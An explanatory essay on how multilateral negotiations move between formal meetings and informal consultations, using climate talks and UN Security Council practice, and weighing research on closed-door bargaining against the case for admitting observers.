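# Informal consultations and who loses access in multilateral technology negotiations

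## How negotiations move between formal and informal meetings

In multilateral negotiations, delegates from many states try to settle a text they can all accept, usually under a treaty or inside an international organisation. Formal meetings follow rules of procedure, with an agenda, recognised speaking rights and usually an official record. Much of the drafting happens in informal consultations, where the same delegates talk outside the formal meeting, usually without an official record. Delegates move constantly between the two, and people with access to one may not have access to the other.

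Moves between formal and informal meetings matter most to observers, who take part without a vote and include UN agencies, campaign groups, research institutes and states that have not joined the treaty. They also matter to governments, since some informal meetings admit only the delegations that a chair invites. In November 2026, Russia held up a Geneva conference on autonomous weapons in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explained on the eve of the conference that the dispute was about whether and when the European Union could speak. Observer organisations had long spoken there by custom.

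The climate talks offer the clearest example of how negotiations move between formal and informal meetings, because their procedures are written down. The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty behind the yearly climate conferences, or COPs. UNFCCC (2025), the treaty secretariat's guide for delegates who chair meetings, sets out who may do what in each type of meeting. Other bodies' procedures differ in detail, sometimes considerably.

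### Rules, consensus and the chair

Rules of procedure set how a body draws up its agenda, who speaks and in what order, how many states must be present and how they make decisions. The parties to the climate treaty (the states that have joined it, plus the European Union) have never adopted theirs. At their first conference, in 1995, they agreed on almost all of the draft rules except rule 42, on voting, and they have applied the draft without that rule at every conference since. Decisions need consensus except in a few cases, such as elections and appeals against a chair's ruling, where votes are possible but almost never happen.

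Consensus means that a text passes if no participating state objects. This is less than unanimity, because a delegation that dislikes much of a text can let it pass and record its reservations in the report of the session. But one formal objection at the moment of adoption stops the text. The secretariat advises the chair to ask first whether the delegate really means to block it. If so, the chair can appeal to the delegation to settle for a reservation, suspend the meeting for further consultations, or postpone the item to a later session. Suspending a formal meeting to consult is therefore one of the standard responses to a deadlock.

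Chairs must be impartial and may not speak for their own country while presiding, but they have a lot of say over access. They keep the list of speakers, decide whom to invite to small meetings, and can close some groups to observers at any time. They can also write a compromise text without asking anyone first, although any party can refuse to discuss it. At the UNFCCC, the chairs of the two subsidiary bodies, which prepare the treaty's technical work, decide whether to invite observers to the expert workshops held between sessions and how many to invite.

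### How observers get in

UN organisations may attend climate conferences as of right. Other intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have to apply for admission by the conference. Once admitted, they may attend its sessions unless a third of the parties present object. By about the time of COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the conference had admitted 2,902 NGOs and 145 intergovernmental organisations, according to UNFCCC's background note on observers. For COP26, observer organisations nominated about 30,000 people for about 10,000 places. Of the observers who took part, 73% were nationals of countries in the UN's regional group of Western European and other states, and 8% were African nationals.

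There are too many organisations for the UNFCCC secretariat to deal with each one individually, so most NGOs belong to one of nine constituencies. These are loose groups for business, environmental organisations, farmers, indigenous peoples, local government, research bodies, trade unions, women and gender, and youth. A constituency passes official information to its members, nominates speakers and helps fill the places at meetings with limited room. UNFCCC told observers before COP30 in 2025 that when delegates fill a room, the secretariat reserves one seat for each constituency. Intergovernmental organisations have no such system.

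Giving a constituency a seat does not give each of its members one. Two networks coordinate the environmental constituency, but 82% of the environmental organisations at COP26 belonged to neither. When the secretariat is too stretched to hand out tickets for a crowded meeting itself, it gives them to those two networks. Academics have a different problem because the secretariat accepts written submissions from organisations but not from individuals. This is awkward for a university that does not take sides when its researchers disagree.

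### One draft text, from plenary and back

In June 2026, delegates met in Bonn for the mid-year session that prepares the annual conference. Their agenda included the Global Goal on Adaptation, the part of the Paris Agreement on preparing for the effects of a warmer climate.

Every item starts in plenary, the formal meeting of all parties. Observers and journalists may attend, and the meeting is webcast. The big negotiating groups speak first, then other groups and single states, then observers if there is time. The main papers come out in the six official UN languages, and the secretariat helps prepare an official report afterwards. Hardly anyone negotiates in plenary. The parties adopt the agenda, assign each item to a smaller group and agree on who will preside over that group.

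Some items go to a contact group, which is open to any party and works only in English. Parties speak in the order they ask to. Observers may sit in unless a third of the parties present object, though the co-chairs can close the meeting to them at any point. If time allows, observers may speak at the end, generally for two minutes, according to UNFCCC's *SB 62 Briefing Sessions for Observers* (2025). The co-chairs summarize the discussion in a draft, revise it after each round and circulate it by email. The secretariat wants each version posted on the public website before the next meeting so that observers can read it too. The group takes no formal decisions. Its work is recorded in the draft, the co-chairs' report to the body that set up the group, and whatever outside reporters write.

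Other items go to informal consultations, either straight from the plenary or through a contact group. Contact groups and informal consultations have the same standing and work in much the same way, except that a single party can keep observers out of informal consultations. In practice, most are open. The adaptation text went to informal consultations, where delegates gave their views on a revised draft in mid-June, with Ricardo Marshall of Barbados and Peter Gerard Wittoeck of Belgium presiding, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), a daily reporting service on environmental talks.

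When consultations stall, the people presiding can send delegates to a drafting group, which diplomats call an "informal informal". LRI (2025), a legal charity that advises developing countries, describes these groups as a way to break deadlocks. Observers may not attend, and parties generally need an invitation, though all parties can normally come if a contact group or a set of consultations created the drafting group. The draft rules do not apply, so there is no quorum and the group settles its own order of speakers. The daily programme does not usually list the meeting, and a delegate may learn the time and place only by being in the right room when someone announces it. People who do not attend see only the resulting text, which goes to the parent group with an oral report. The parent group may accept the text, send it back for more work or reject it.

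If the parent group agrees on a text, the secretariat translates it into the six languages and publishes it as a numbered document for the closing plenary. Any party may still object there, so a delegation that missed the drafting group has lost no formal rights. To object, however, it would have to undo a deal others have already made, late in the session and in front of everyone.

If the parties do not reach agreement, they can still adopt a short procedural conclusion with a footnote pointing to the latest draft, so that the next session can start from it. If they cannot agree even on that, rule 16 automatically carries the item over to the next session, and the negotiators start again from nothing. The adaptation talks in Bonn ended this way, according to Mustaqeem's *Global Goal on Adaptation* (2026). On many items, delegates could not agree to pass on any document that recorded their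 progress, according to IISD's *Progress Hard to Find at 2026 Bonn Climate Change Conference* (2026).

The item came back in November at COP31 in Antalya. Carbon Brief's *Civil society hits out at ‘terrible COP’ that is ‘abject failure’* (2026) reports that on 20 November, the last scheduled day, people there were still waiting for a new adaptation draft while civil society groups denounced the process to the press. Governments were waiting too. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write that no texts had been available since 19 November and that the presidency released the final versions only in the early hours of 22 November. Their publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and much of their account rests on unnamed sources. The parties adopted an adaptation decision in the closing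 plenary. They failed to agree on the conference's main political text, the "Antalya Pact", as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) confirms.

### Four kinds of access

Access means four separate things: being in the room, being able to speak, seeing the draft text, and having a record afterwards. In practice, participants can have almost any combination of these, though people tend to talk as if having one meant having them all.

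Observers at the climate talks can read a draft on the website even if they were not in the drafting group that rewrote it. In Antalya, by contrast, many delegates could attend and speak but did not have the text for about two days. Observers at the climate talks usually attend without speaking. By default they sit in the back rows and may speak only if time and the parties allow. They cannot propose a topic for negotiation and have to find a party willing to raise it. Even in plenary, their opportunities to speak vary from year to year. The nine observer constituencies used 58 at COP26 and 16 at the previous conference.

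The UN Security Council sometimes holds private meetings that other states may ask to observe. The secretariat makes a verbatim record, which it keeps in its offices and does not publish. States that "have taken part" may consult the record at any time, but Sievers and Daws (2019) point out in *Formal private meeting with OPCW Director-General taps underused Security Council format* that this is commonly read to mean the states that spoke. On that reading, a state that only listened has no right to consult the record later unless the Council grants one.

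People who were not in the room can also get a fair account of informal consultations. During COP30 the Brazilian presidency held consultations on four disputed subjects, and one of its officials invited the parties to a "collective therapy session". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 November 2025* (2025) recorded that the Arab Group and the African Group disliked having the four subjects combined. This record is unofficial and binds no delegation, but it may be more useful than the official report of a plenary to an outside expert trying to work out which government needs persuading.

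### Informal does not mean closed

A meeting is formal or informal depending on the rules it runs under, and open or closed depending on who may attend. The Security Council is the clearest example of the difference, because its members have created a format for nearly every combination.

| Meeting | Status | Who may attend | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate plenary | Formal | Parties, observers, media | Webcast and official report |
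| Security Council private meeting | Formal | Council members, and others with the Council's consent | Verbatim, unpublished |
| Climate informal consultations | Informal | All parties, usually observers | Drafts and a report to the parent body |
| Arria-formula meeting | Informal | Council members and invited speakers, often a wider audience | None official, often a webcast |
| Climate drafting group | Informal | Parties, generally by invitation | Report to the parent body |
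| Security Council closed consultations | Informal | Council members and UN briefers | None public |

Arria-formula meetings are named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who started them in 1992 after he could find no formal way for the UN Security Council to hear a Croatian priest describe the violence in Bosnia. These informal meetings exist largely to let outsiders in. Of the 22 held in 2019, 17 were webcast and all but five had speakers from civil society, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2020). However, one or more members can block the webcast of a meeting that other members have called, according to the Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that tracks the Council's practice.

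In November 2019 the UN Security Council moved its monthly briefing on Syria's chemical weapons from closed consultations to a formal private meeting, which let in more people. The Council wanted to hear directly from the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. That body is independent of the UN, and by custom only UN officials brief the consultations, so a UN disarmament official had usually given the briefing instead. The formal meeting also allowed Syria to speak, which it could not have done in consultations. Reid's *Informal Consultations* describes the full Council's consultations as closed to non-members and completely off the record. Neither format admitted the press or public.

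### Breakdown, closure and cost

The usual complaint about informal talks combines three claims: work moves to informal talks when formal ones break down, informal talks are closed, and closed talks disadvantage particular people and may make the result worse. Each claim can be true without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

Breakdown sometimes leads straight to informal talks. In March 2018 the Security Council voted down a formal briefing on human rights in Syria by the UN's human rights commissioner, and members immediately held an Arria-formula meeting instead. Conferences can also go ahead in informal mode, with their formal rules or agenda not in force. But the climate parties send items to informal consultations on the first day of every session, before anything has gone wrong, so informal talks are poor evidence of a breakdown. Sometimes delegates use them to prevent one.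 Down To Earth's *COP30 Diary (November 10, 2025)* (2025) reported that COP30 opened without the customary fight over the agenda because of a compromise that left the contentious subjects to consultations by the presidency. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025) shows those consultations under way a day later. In June, the chairs of the subsidiary bodies had already received a mandate to consult on one of these subjects, the duty of developed countries to provide climate finance, as part of the deal on their agendas, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 14 November 2025* (2025). In Geneva, the fight over observers came before the breakdown and helped to cause it.

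When a chair has discretion to close a meeting, or one party has the right to object, the word "informal" on the schedule is a poor guide to whether the meeting is closed, so access has to be checked meeting by meeting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 15 June 2026* (2026) names Kuwait as the country that opposed extending a programme on cutting emissions during informal consultations in Bonn. Reporters might have been unable to report anything from a drafting group at the same talks.

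The claim about harm is the hardest of the three to establish, and it combines two claims. The first, that people shut out of a closed meeting lose something, is nearly true by definition once it is clear which of the four kinds of access they have lost. The second, that the agreement comes out worse, has to be tested against what the same states would have agreed in an open meeting. Openness also has drawbacks. Arria-formula meetings began as private conversations, and The Procedure of the UN Security Council warns that speakers from conflict zones, who may put themselves and their families at risk, will be more careful on the record than in confidence.

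There are four competing views on how to handle access to informal meetings. Defenders of closed rooms hold that delegates need privacy to reach agreement. Britain's representative made a version of this argument in 2019, when she said that an open chemical weapons briefing would mean "a lot of 'playing to the gallery'". Others want observers in the room because they bring expertise that delegations lack and make a complicated process visible to the public. A third group thinks excluded states matter more than excluded observers, and points to the World Trade Organization's invitation-only Green Rooms or to the developing-country groups that, by Chatterjee and Kung's account, nobody consulted in the last days at Antalya. A fourth would move blocked talks to another forum, because consensus lets one or two states stop the rest. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules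 on AI weapons*, gives this as the reason the Geneva conference failed to launch treaty negotiations.

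## The case for closed rooms

The case for closed rooms is that they make it easier for delegates to compromise. No government gets everything it wants in a shared text, so each has to give something up. If people at home see this happen, the delegate, or the minister who sent them, may face hostile coverage or complaints from an industry that expected protection. Political scientists call the penalty for backing down in public an audience cost. Repeating the opening position carries no such penalty, so delegates with an audience tend to keep repeating it. Behind a closed door, a delegate can ask what the other side would give in return for a concession, and can drop the idea if the answer is disappointing.

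An invented example shows how an audience could stop a deal that both sides want. Suppose each of two delegates gains 4 from a deal but loses 5 if seen to concede. In public, accepting leaves each delegate with 4 − 5 = −1 and refusing leaves them with 0, so both refuse. In private, nobody sees them concede, so each gains 4 by accepting and both accept. Closing the room changes the outcome only if the loss from being seen to concede is larger than the gain from the deal. If the loss were 3, both delegates would accept even in public, with a net gain of 1.

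Most real concessions are part of a package. One government might care most about funding and another about how often it has to file reports, so each can give way on the subject it cares less about. In public, whoever makes the first offer seems to have conceded something and got nothing back, because the other side has not yet made its offer. Negotiation theorists call this kind of trading integrative bargaining. In *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?* (2006), the political scientist Daniel Naurin summarised their view that it depends on people sharing information and speaking candidly, which they stop doing when others are watching.

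### What the bargaining studies found

David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) turns the argument into a game-theoretic model. Two representatives negotiate, and members of the public cannot tell whether their own representative shares their views. The representatives care about the outcome and about whether the public will think them loyal. If they care enough about looking loyal, negotiating in public makes them follow the public's wishes more closely, which is the usual argument for transparency. But it also leads them to take uncompromising positions to prove their loyalty, which makes the talks more likely to fail. Stasavage's evidence comes from eighteenth-century disputes about publicity in national parliaments and the later dispute about opening the EU's Council of Ministers, where national governments negotiate laws. These cases fit the model but cannot show how many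 agreements open negotiations have prevented.

*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models governments that doubt their delegates' skill at reading the other side. When a government can watch the whole negotiation, less skilled delegates bargain more aggressively to protect their reputations. Behind closed doors, the government sees the final outcome but not how the delegate reached it, so a delegate is still held responsible if the audience at home objects to the published text.

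Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, modeled how one side can gain by making the other refuse. Congress sends the president a bill, and the president signs or vetoes it while voters watch. The voters do not know how extreme the president is, and Congress wants the president to look extreme. So Congress sometimes sends a bill that it knows the president will veto, although both sides would have preferred a compromise to the existing law. Congress and the president know each other's preferences perfectly, so they fail to compromise only because voters are watching. McCarty used the Keystone oil pipeline as an example in The Monkey Cage's *Where do vetoes come from* (2015). Congress passed a bill approving the pipeline, which polls consistently showed voters liked, despite Barack Obama's firm veto threat and little chance of overriding him. A delegation at a treaty conference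 could do the same by proposing a popular text that it expects a rival to block.

Testing a prediction of their model on data from 1956 to 1992, Groseclose and McCarty found that a president's approval fell by about two percentage points after the veto of a major bill. This complicates the basic case for closed rooms, because these voters punished the side that refused. A delegate who would lose support by blocking a popular agreement may be more willing to sign it in public than in private. Provoking a refusal can also backfire. In the survey experiment in *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*, people who knew that Congress had provoked a veto were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure.

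*Deliberation behind closed doors* is Naurin's study of business lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm. He interviewed lobbying consultants about hypothetical scenarios and compared their answers with previously confidential lobbying letters. Lobbyists stressed their own group's interests more in public than in private, which supports the negotiation theorists. But even in the most secretive meetings, successful lobbyists relied more on arguments than on threats and promises. However, lobbyists do not have to agree on a text with each other, and Naurin acknowledged that only a study of real decision-making could show whether openness makes agreement harder.

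Evidence from the Council of Ministers is less favourable to closed rooms. Hagemann and Franchino (2016), in *Transparency vs efficiency?*, studied 1999 to 2014, when the Council began publishing more of its records and grew from 15 members to more than 25. The average time from proposal to adopted law fell from 24 months in the first five years to 17 in the last five, and the drops in the number of laws did not coincide with new transparency rules. One of the 23 ministers and officials they interviewed said of the rules on minutes and records, "I have never experienced that negotiations broke down due to procedural rules." Novak and Hillebrandt, in *Analysing the trade-off between transparency and efficiency in the Council*, drew on interviews and the Council's replies to requests for undisclosed documents, and concluded that there is no simple trade-off between openness and efficiency.

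Hagemann and Franchino's results have limits that matter for treaty talks. They could not credit transparency with the faster pace because too much else changed in the EU during those years. They also studied the publication of records, not who was allowed in the room. Several interviewees thought that public records could make agreement harder when every government had a veto and cared a great deal about the subject. That situation is uncommon in the Council, where more than 85% of laws now need only a qualified majority, but normal in talks that work by consensus.

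### Sensitive information and crowded rooms

Some information is too sensitive for an open meeting. Governments discussing weapons or military bases, for example, may need to describe things that would help an attacker. This is a good reason to close a meeting, but only while delegates discuss that information. The chair can send observers out and let them back in afterwards.

Governments also want to hide the least they would accept, since a government that reveals its minimum is likely to get no more than that. Excluding observers does little to help, because the governments they need to hide it from are the ones they are negotiating with. The United States reportedly asked for a closed drafting group on the Council of Europe's AI treaty to keep its negotiating positions from becoming public, a reason closer to the argument about audiences.

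The size of the room is a more practical problem. Shortly before the 2015 Paris summit, climate negotiators in Bonn had fewer than three formal days left. Pashley reports in *NGOs criticise closed-door UN climate negotiating sessions* that their draft had grown from 20 pages to 34 and contained more than 900 square brackets, which mark wording that the parties have not agreed. In a single room, working eight hours a day, delegates would have had less than two minutes for each bracket. They split into smaller groups instead, which excluded observers after a request from Japan.

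Richard Black, who directed the think tank ECIU, defended the closed groups at the time. He said that in an ideal world every session would be open, but that at UN climate talks "the really hard work has always been done behind closed doors". Black was right that delegates needed to divide the work. But observers rarely speak at the climate talks, so they take up seats but very little time. If too many people want to speak, delegates are slowing the meeting down.

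### Whose opinion costs the delegate

A delegate's most immediate audience is the ministry that wrote their instructions. The ministry learns about concessions from the delegate's own reports, so closing the room hides nothing from it. Closing the room only matters for people, such as voters and lobby groups, who would otherwise hear about the talks from observers or journalists.

Naurin argued that scholars on the two sides of this debate imagine different audiences. Supporters of openness imagine citizens, who expect a delegate to give reasons that appeal to the common good. Defenders of closed rooms imagine constituents, who have already made up their minds and want someone to fight for them. A farm lobby following a tariff negotiation probably behaves like constituents. A dull technical text may have no outside audience, even with observers in the room, because nobody reports what they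 saw.

The delegate's own government can also raise or lower the audience cost. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck ran a large randomised experiment on how people rate a US president after each possible outcome of an international crisis. The results supported the idea that presidents control the size of their audience costs before any fighting starts, and can make them very large. Military crises get far more attention than most negotiations, so the effect is probably weaker at a climate or trade conference. Still, a minister who announces a red line before a meeting creates much of the cost that the closed room is meant to remove.

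Sometimes the audience that matters is other governments. *The Sound of Silence*, a study of 218 rounds of US negotiations for overseas military bases between 1939 and 1971, found strong support for the idea that a state's international power position and strategic context shape how leaders control information, even after accounting for domestic politics. A government might similarly worry more about its allies or negotiating group than about its voters, and excluding campaigners does not help its delegate if those allies are still in the room.

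### Leaks

A closed room removes the audience cost only if people keep quiet about what happened in it. In the invented example, if a leak has probability p, accepting the deal in private is worth 4 − 5p to each delegate, so both should still accept as long as they think p is below 0.8.

However, a leak can do more damage than openness would have. In *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations*, Castle and Pelc (2019) collected 120 leaks from trade talks between 2006 and 2015. Most of the leaks seem to have come from the EU, and they mainly served people who wanted to limit what their side had promised. Using a leak from the Canada-EU talks, they also found that a negotiating text gets more negative coverage when it is leaked than when officials release it. If each delegate lost 8 instead of 5 from a leaked concession, both would refuse the private deal once a leak was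 more than 50% likely.

People may also be less candid if they think someone might leak. Fehrler and Hahn (2020), in *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks*, tested this in a laboratory with 90 participants under each set of rules. In each round, three experts advised two decision-makers on a project, which went ahead only if both decision-makers agreed. Some projects were worthwhile overall but helped one decision-maker's group and hurt the other's. Experts who knew that a project was worthwhile told the other experts 68% of the time when their discussions were secret, 52% when they were public, and 53% when they were secret but the experts could leak. Leaks occurred in 46.6% of the rounds with a worthwhile project, and the total payoff was highest when nobody could leak. A closed meeting that often leaks may therefore give delegates few of the benefits of privacy while still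 keeping others out.

### What else privacy hides

In the same experiment, secrecy also produced more worthwhile projects partly because it kept the losers from finding out in time. In one set of rounds, a worthwhile project gave one group 15 and cost the other 5. Under secrecy, the decision-makers saw the experts' recommendation without knowing which group would lose, and they usually followed it. When the losing group's decision-maker found out, they almost always voted no. Keeping the losers uninformed was fair enough in the laboratory, where the computer drew the winners and losers again each round. Governments do not take turns like this, and a small importing country may lose every time.

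Privacy also makes it easier to bluff. In Hagemann and Franchino's model, a government demands an amendment and may threaten to vote against the whole law without it. Some governments would carry out the threat and others would accept the law anyway, but the rest of the Council cannot tell which. Without an official record of positions, a government risks little embarrassment by bluffing. If the others suspect that many governments are bluffing, they sometimes reject an amendment from one that meant its threat, and the law fails. Publishing each government's position makes bluffing more embarrassing. This audience cost makes the remaining threats easier to believe, which helps the governments agree.

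A closed room also protects a delegate who does not want a deal. Suppose a government would lose 1 unit by accepting an agreement. If it blocked the agreement openly, public anger would make it lose 2. In public it accepts, because that is the smaller loss. In private it can block the agreement without losing anything. Whether closing the room helps produce an agreement therefore depends on whether the public would be angrier about a concession or a refusal, which varies by subject.

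### Leaving out states as well as observers

The argument about audience costs mainly supports excluding people who might tell the public what they saw. It can also justify excluding governments when a delegate is worried about another government. For example, a delegate from a large negotiating group may be unable to explore a compromise in front of its other members. The argument about the size of the room applies more directly to governments, because delegates are the ones who speak. If 190 delegations each spoke for one minute about a single bracketed passage, they would need more than three hours.

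But a government outside the room can lose much more than an observer can. Suppose that the private deal worth 4 to each of two delegates also leaves a third country worse off by 10. The two delegates still accept, although the three countries together are worse off by 2. The third country can still object under consensus, but doing so that late is hard. Evidence suggests that governments settle trade disputes more often behind closed doors. But *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that private consultations also let them make deals at other countries' expense.

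In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman report a laboratory experiment in which participants used private channels to make backroom deals when they had to compete for favours from whoever held power. When the experimenters made all communication public, participants competed less and the outcomes were more equal. The participants were bargaining over how to share a benefit, so the experiment offers little evidence on whether privacy creates agreements that would not otherwise exist. But it suggests that private talks most benefit people with something to offer the powerful.

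Defenders of closed rooms reasonably reply that opening the official meeting may push the bargaining somewhere even less accessible. After the EU opened more of the Council's meetings, Margot Wallström, a vice-president of the European Commission, said that the important compromises were now made over dinners and lunches. Naurin warned that weaker participants could be left out when the real negotiation happens outside the official meeting, although he noted that nobody had yet studied this empirically. If they are left out, a meeting that admits every delegation but no observers could be better for small countries than an open meeting followed by a private lunch.

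## The case for observers in the room

In 2017, officials from more than 100 governments met in Bonn to work on the Paris Agreement's transparency rules, which govern how countries report on their climate promises. The officers running the talks closed them to observers. Wael Hmaidan, director of the environmental coalition Climate Action Network International, co-wrote an op-ed objecting to the decision. He argued with his co-writers that the excluded observers had expertise in transparency, would have made governments more accountable, and would later help monitor emission cuts and climate finance.

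People who want observers in the room often combine several arguments. They say that observers have technical knowledge that governments lack and help small delegations keep up with meetings they cannot attend. They also say that observers may let the public hold its negotiators to account, and may support and monitor the agreement once it exists. These arguments depend on different premises, and some would justify much less than a seat in the room.

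### Technical knowledge

Outside knowledge can improve a text only if an observer knows something useful that the delegations do not. Delegates must also be able to judge whether it is true and hear it while they can still change the wording.

In *States, NGOs, and International Environmental Institutions* (1997), the legal scholar Kal Raustiala argued that governments admit NGOs because doing so helps governments. He thought NGOs' skills and resources made states better at regulating global problems, so he saw their growing presence as a sign that the state was expanding. He tested the argument on the restructuring of the World Bank's environment fund. NGOs can help delegates judge what a policy would do, and an NGO that knows what several governments want may spot a compromise they have missed. Observers may therefore sometimes make agreement easier, a benefit that defenders of closed rooms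 tend to overlook.

But if governments admit NGOs because they are useful, they can also exclude them when they are not. Raustiala's *The Role of NGOs in International Treaty-Making* (2011) describes NGOs as important players whose roles states still largely control. His theory explains why states admit NGOs, but it does not establish a right to be admitted.

Observers also have their own interests and will slant what they tell delegates. Raustiala, quoted by Vikberg in *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, answered that having many sources provides "a check on exaggeration, obfuscation, and poor logic and data". This works only if the sources disagree and know enough to correct each other. It would fail where nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge works for the companies concerned, and some treaties may come close to that. Melissa Durkee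 (2019), another legal scholar, notes that business expertise can appear indispensable to the treaties that keep cargo ships and aeroplanes moving.

### The price of a flawed text

In the invented example from the case for closed rooms, two delegates each gain 4 from a private deal but would lose 5 if seen to concede. Suppose a text written in private has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that outside experts would have caught, and that this flaw would reduce each side's gain by 6. Each side's average gain is then 4 − 3 = 1. If the chance of a flaw is 80%, the average gain is 4 − 4.8 = −0.8. Both sides do better without the deal once a flaw is more than two-thirds likely.

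Opening the room would not help these two delegates, because both would refuse in public. But if the experts can read the draft without watching the bargaining or learning who said what, they can find and correct the flaw while the concessions stay private, and the deal is worth 4 again.

Sometimes readers can tell from a draft who conceded, for example because a government's opening position was already public. If the chance of that is q, the deal with expert review is worth 4 − 5q. Review is then worth the risk if q is below 0.6 when a flaw is 50% likely, or below 0.12 when a flaw is only 10% likely. Outside review therefore matters most on new or very technical subjects, where delegations are likely to make mistakes, and much less where ministries have good specialists of their own.

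These numbers overstate the experts' value because they are based on experts catching every flaw. If experts caught half, the deal would be worth 2.5 at a 50% risk. The numbers also apply only if the flaw hurts the people negotiating. If it hurts a third country, or a government ten years from now, the delegates have little reason to ask for help.

Experts also learn less from reading the text than from hearing the discussion. An expert may mark a vague clause as a mistake when the delegates left it vague on purpose so that both sides could sign. Someone who had heard the discussion would know the vagueness was deliberate. Delegates could explain such clauses to the reviewers, though they may prefer not to put the reason in writing.

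### Small delegations

At the climate conferences between 1995 and 2004, the United States sent about 71 delegates on average and the Bahamas sent two. Two people can attend at most two meetings at once. *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (2024) argues more generally that states are formally equal in UN talks, but many struggle to participate meaningfully in complex and technical ones, partly because their delegations are small. An observer in a meeting that a small delegation cannot attend can tell the delegation what happened there.

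Observers can help a small delegation only if they can get into the meetings it misses and will report them fairly. Small delegations most need this help when the talks split into many drafting groups, but those groups are closed to observers. Small states can also cover for each other through their negotiating groups, which makes them less dependent on observers.

*A closer look at the information provision rationale* (Böhmelt, 2012) indirectly tests whether governments short of expertise turn to outsiders. It records which national climate delegations between 1995 and 2004 included people from NGOs, companies and other non-government bodies. If governments invite outsiders for their knowledge, Böhmelt reasoned, countries with weak civil services and countries most at risk from climate change should invite the most. Vanuatu fits the theory, since it tended to appoint NGO representatives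 skilled in environmental law.

About three-quarters of the delegations, unlike Vanuatu's, had no outsiders. The estimated chance of having at least one rose from about 16% for countries with the weakest civil services to 37% for those with the strongest. Members of the Alliance of Small Island States, which are especially threatened by rising seas, had a 9% chance, against 27% for other countries. Böhmelt suggested that weak governments may lack the money to bring outsiders or the capacity to find them, and that democracies may invite them out of habit or to deflect criticism at home. He could not tell from his data which explanation was right, and his results for business groups on their own were inconclusive.

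This is fairly strong evidence that governments do not put outsiders on their delegations mainly to learn from them. It is weaker evidence against admitting observers. A government usually has to pay the expenses of its delegation, while observers pay their own, so a country that cannot afford to bring a lawyer might still be glad to have one there as an observer. However, the observers who can pay their own way may not be the ones a small island state would have picked.

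### Accountability and what happens after signing

Observers can hold negotiators accountable only if they see what the negotiators do and tell people who care enough to react. Gampfer (2013) wrote in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* that activists and political scientists agree that democratic legitimacy is one of the main benefits of involving civil society in the climate talks, which take place far from the citizens they affect. Transparency International's *Climate talks* describes scrutiny as one of the best ways to make policy serve the majority instead of an influential few.

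This is the audience cost again, presented as a benefit. Campaigners cannot consistently claim both that observers discipline negotiators and that observers have no effect on the bargaining. They can reply that on some subjects, such as a popular climate measure, the public would punish obstruction more than compromise. They can also ask governments to publish a record after the deal, so that voters see each concession next to what their government got for it, though a delegate who expects publication may still be cautious.

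Somebody has to check whether governments keep their promises after they sign a treaty. International organisations rarely have the means to do this, according to *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015), and NGOs are often closer to the people who would notice a violation. But anyone can check a government against a published treaty, so a group's usefulness as a monitor gives it only a weak claim to a seat while governments write the text.

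Hmaidan's complaint is stronger than this, because the Bonn meeting was writing the reporting rules themselves, and people who check emissions figures for a living know which numbers a government can fudge. This is the argument from technical knowledge, and showing these experts the draft would meet much of it. Support at home is harder to predict. A group that took part may defend the agreement, or it may campaign against it with inside information after its proposals lose.

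### Access and influence

Tallberg and colleagues treat the relationship between NGOs and officials as a trade. Officials need to know what a policy would do, how the people affected see it, and whether governments are complying. NGOs have some of this information and want access to decisions. Officials let them in even though they know the information will be slanted, because this takes fewer resources than collecting it themselves. Some of the slant ends up in the policy.

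They tested the theory with a survey between December 2011 and July 2012. They contacted 900 NGOs active in the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States, and 423 completed the questionnaire. Each rated its own influence from 1 to 10. With other factors held constant, an NGO with many opportunities for access rated itself higher than one with none, by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at the Environment Programme and 3.6 in the three regional organisations. Supplying information very often added about 2.3 points at the UN but made no detectable difference in the regional organisations, possibly because more of the NGOs there worked on human rights and security, where governments guard their control.

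The number of staff and the use of public campaigns made no consistent difference to NGOs' influence. In 19 interviews, UN officials and national representatives mostly attributed that influence to expertise, knowledge of affected people's views, and informal contacts. A Swiss representative thought it essential for NGOs to have access to as many discussions among states as possible.

The survey's main weakness is that NGOs rated their own influence. Tallberg and colleagues checked for some obvious biases and found, for instance, that groups funded by membership fees did not rate themselves higher than others. But a group that feels influential may also recall having more access, and a single survey cannot show whether the access or the feeling of influence came first. The results also cover all stages from agenda-setting to implementation, so they may not hold for the last days of a treaty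 negotiation.

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, set a harder test, counting influence only where NGOs deliberately passed on information that changed how negotiators behaved. By this standard, a phrase that appears in both an NGO's paper and the treaty is weak evidence, since the delegates might have written it anyway. Corell and Betsill (2001), in *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, applied the test to the talks on the desertification treaty and the Kyoto Protocol and found that NGOs had more influence on desertification. Earth Restoration Service's *NGOs in International Environmental Negotiations* explains the gap by the timing of NGOs' involvement, the stakes for governments and the presence of rival groups, all of which involve more than access to the room. Betsill and Corell's later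 book, *NGO Diplomacy*, treats access as one factor among several, alongside how well NGOs coordinate and whether they have allies among the states.

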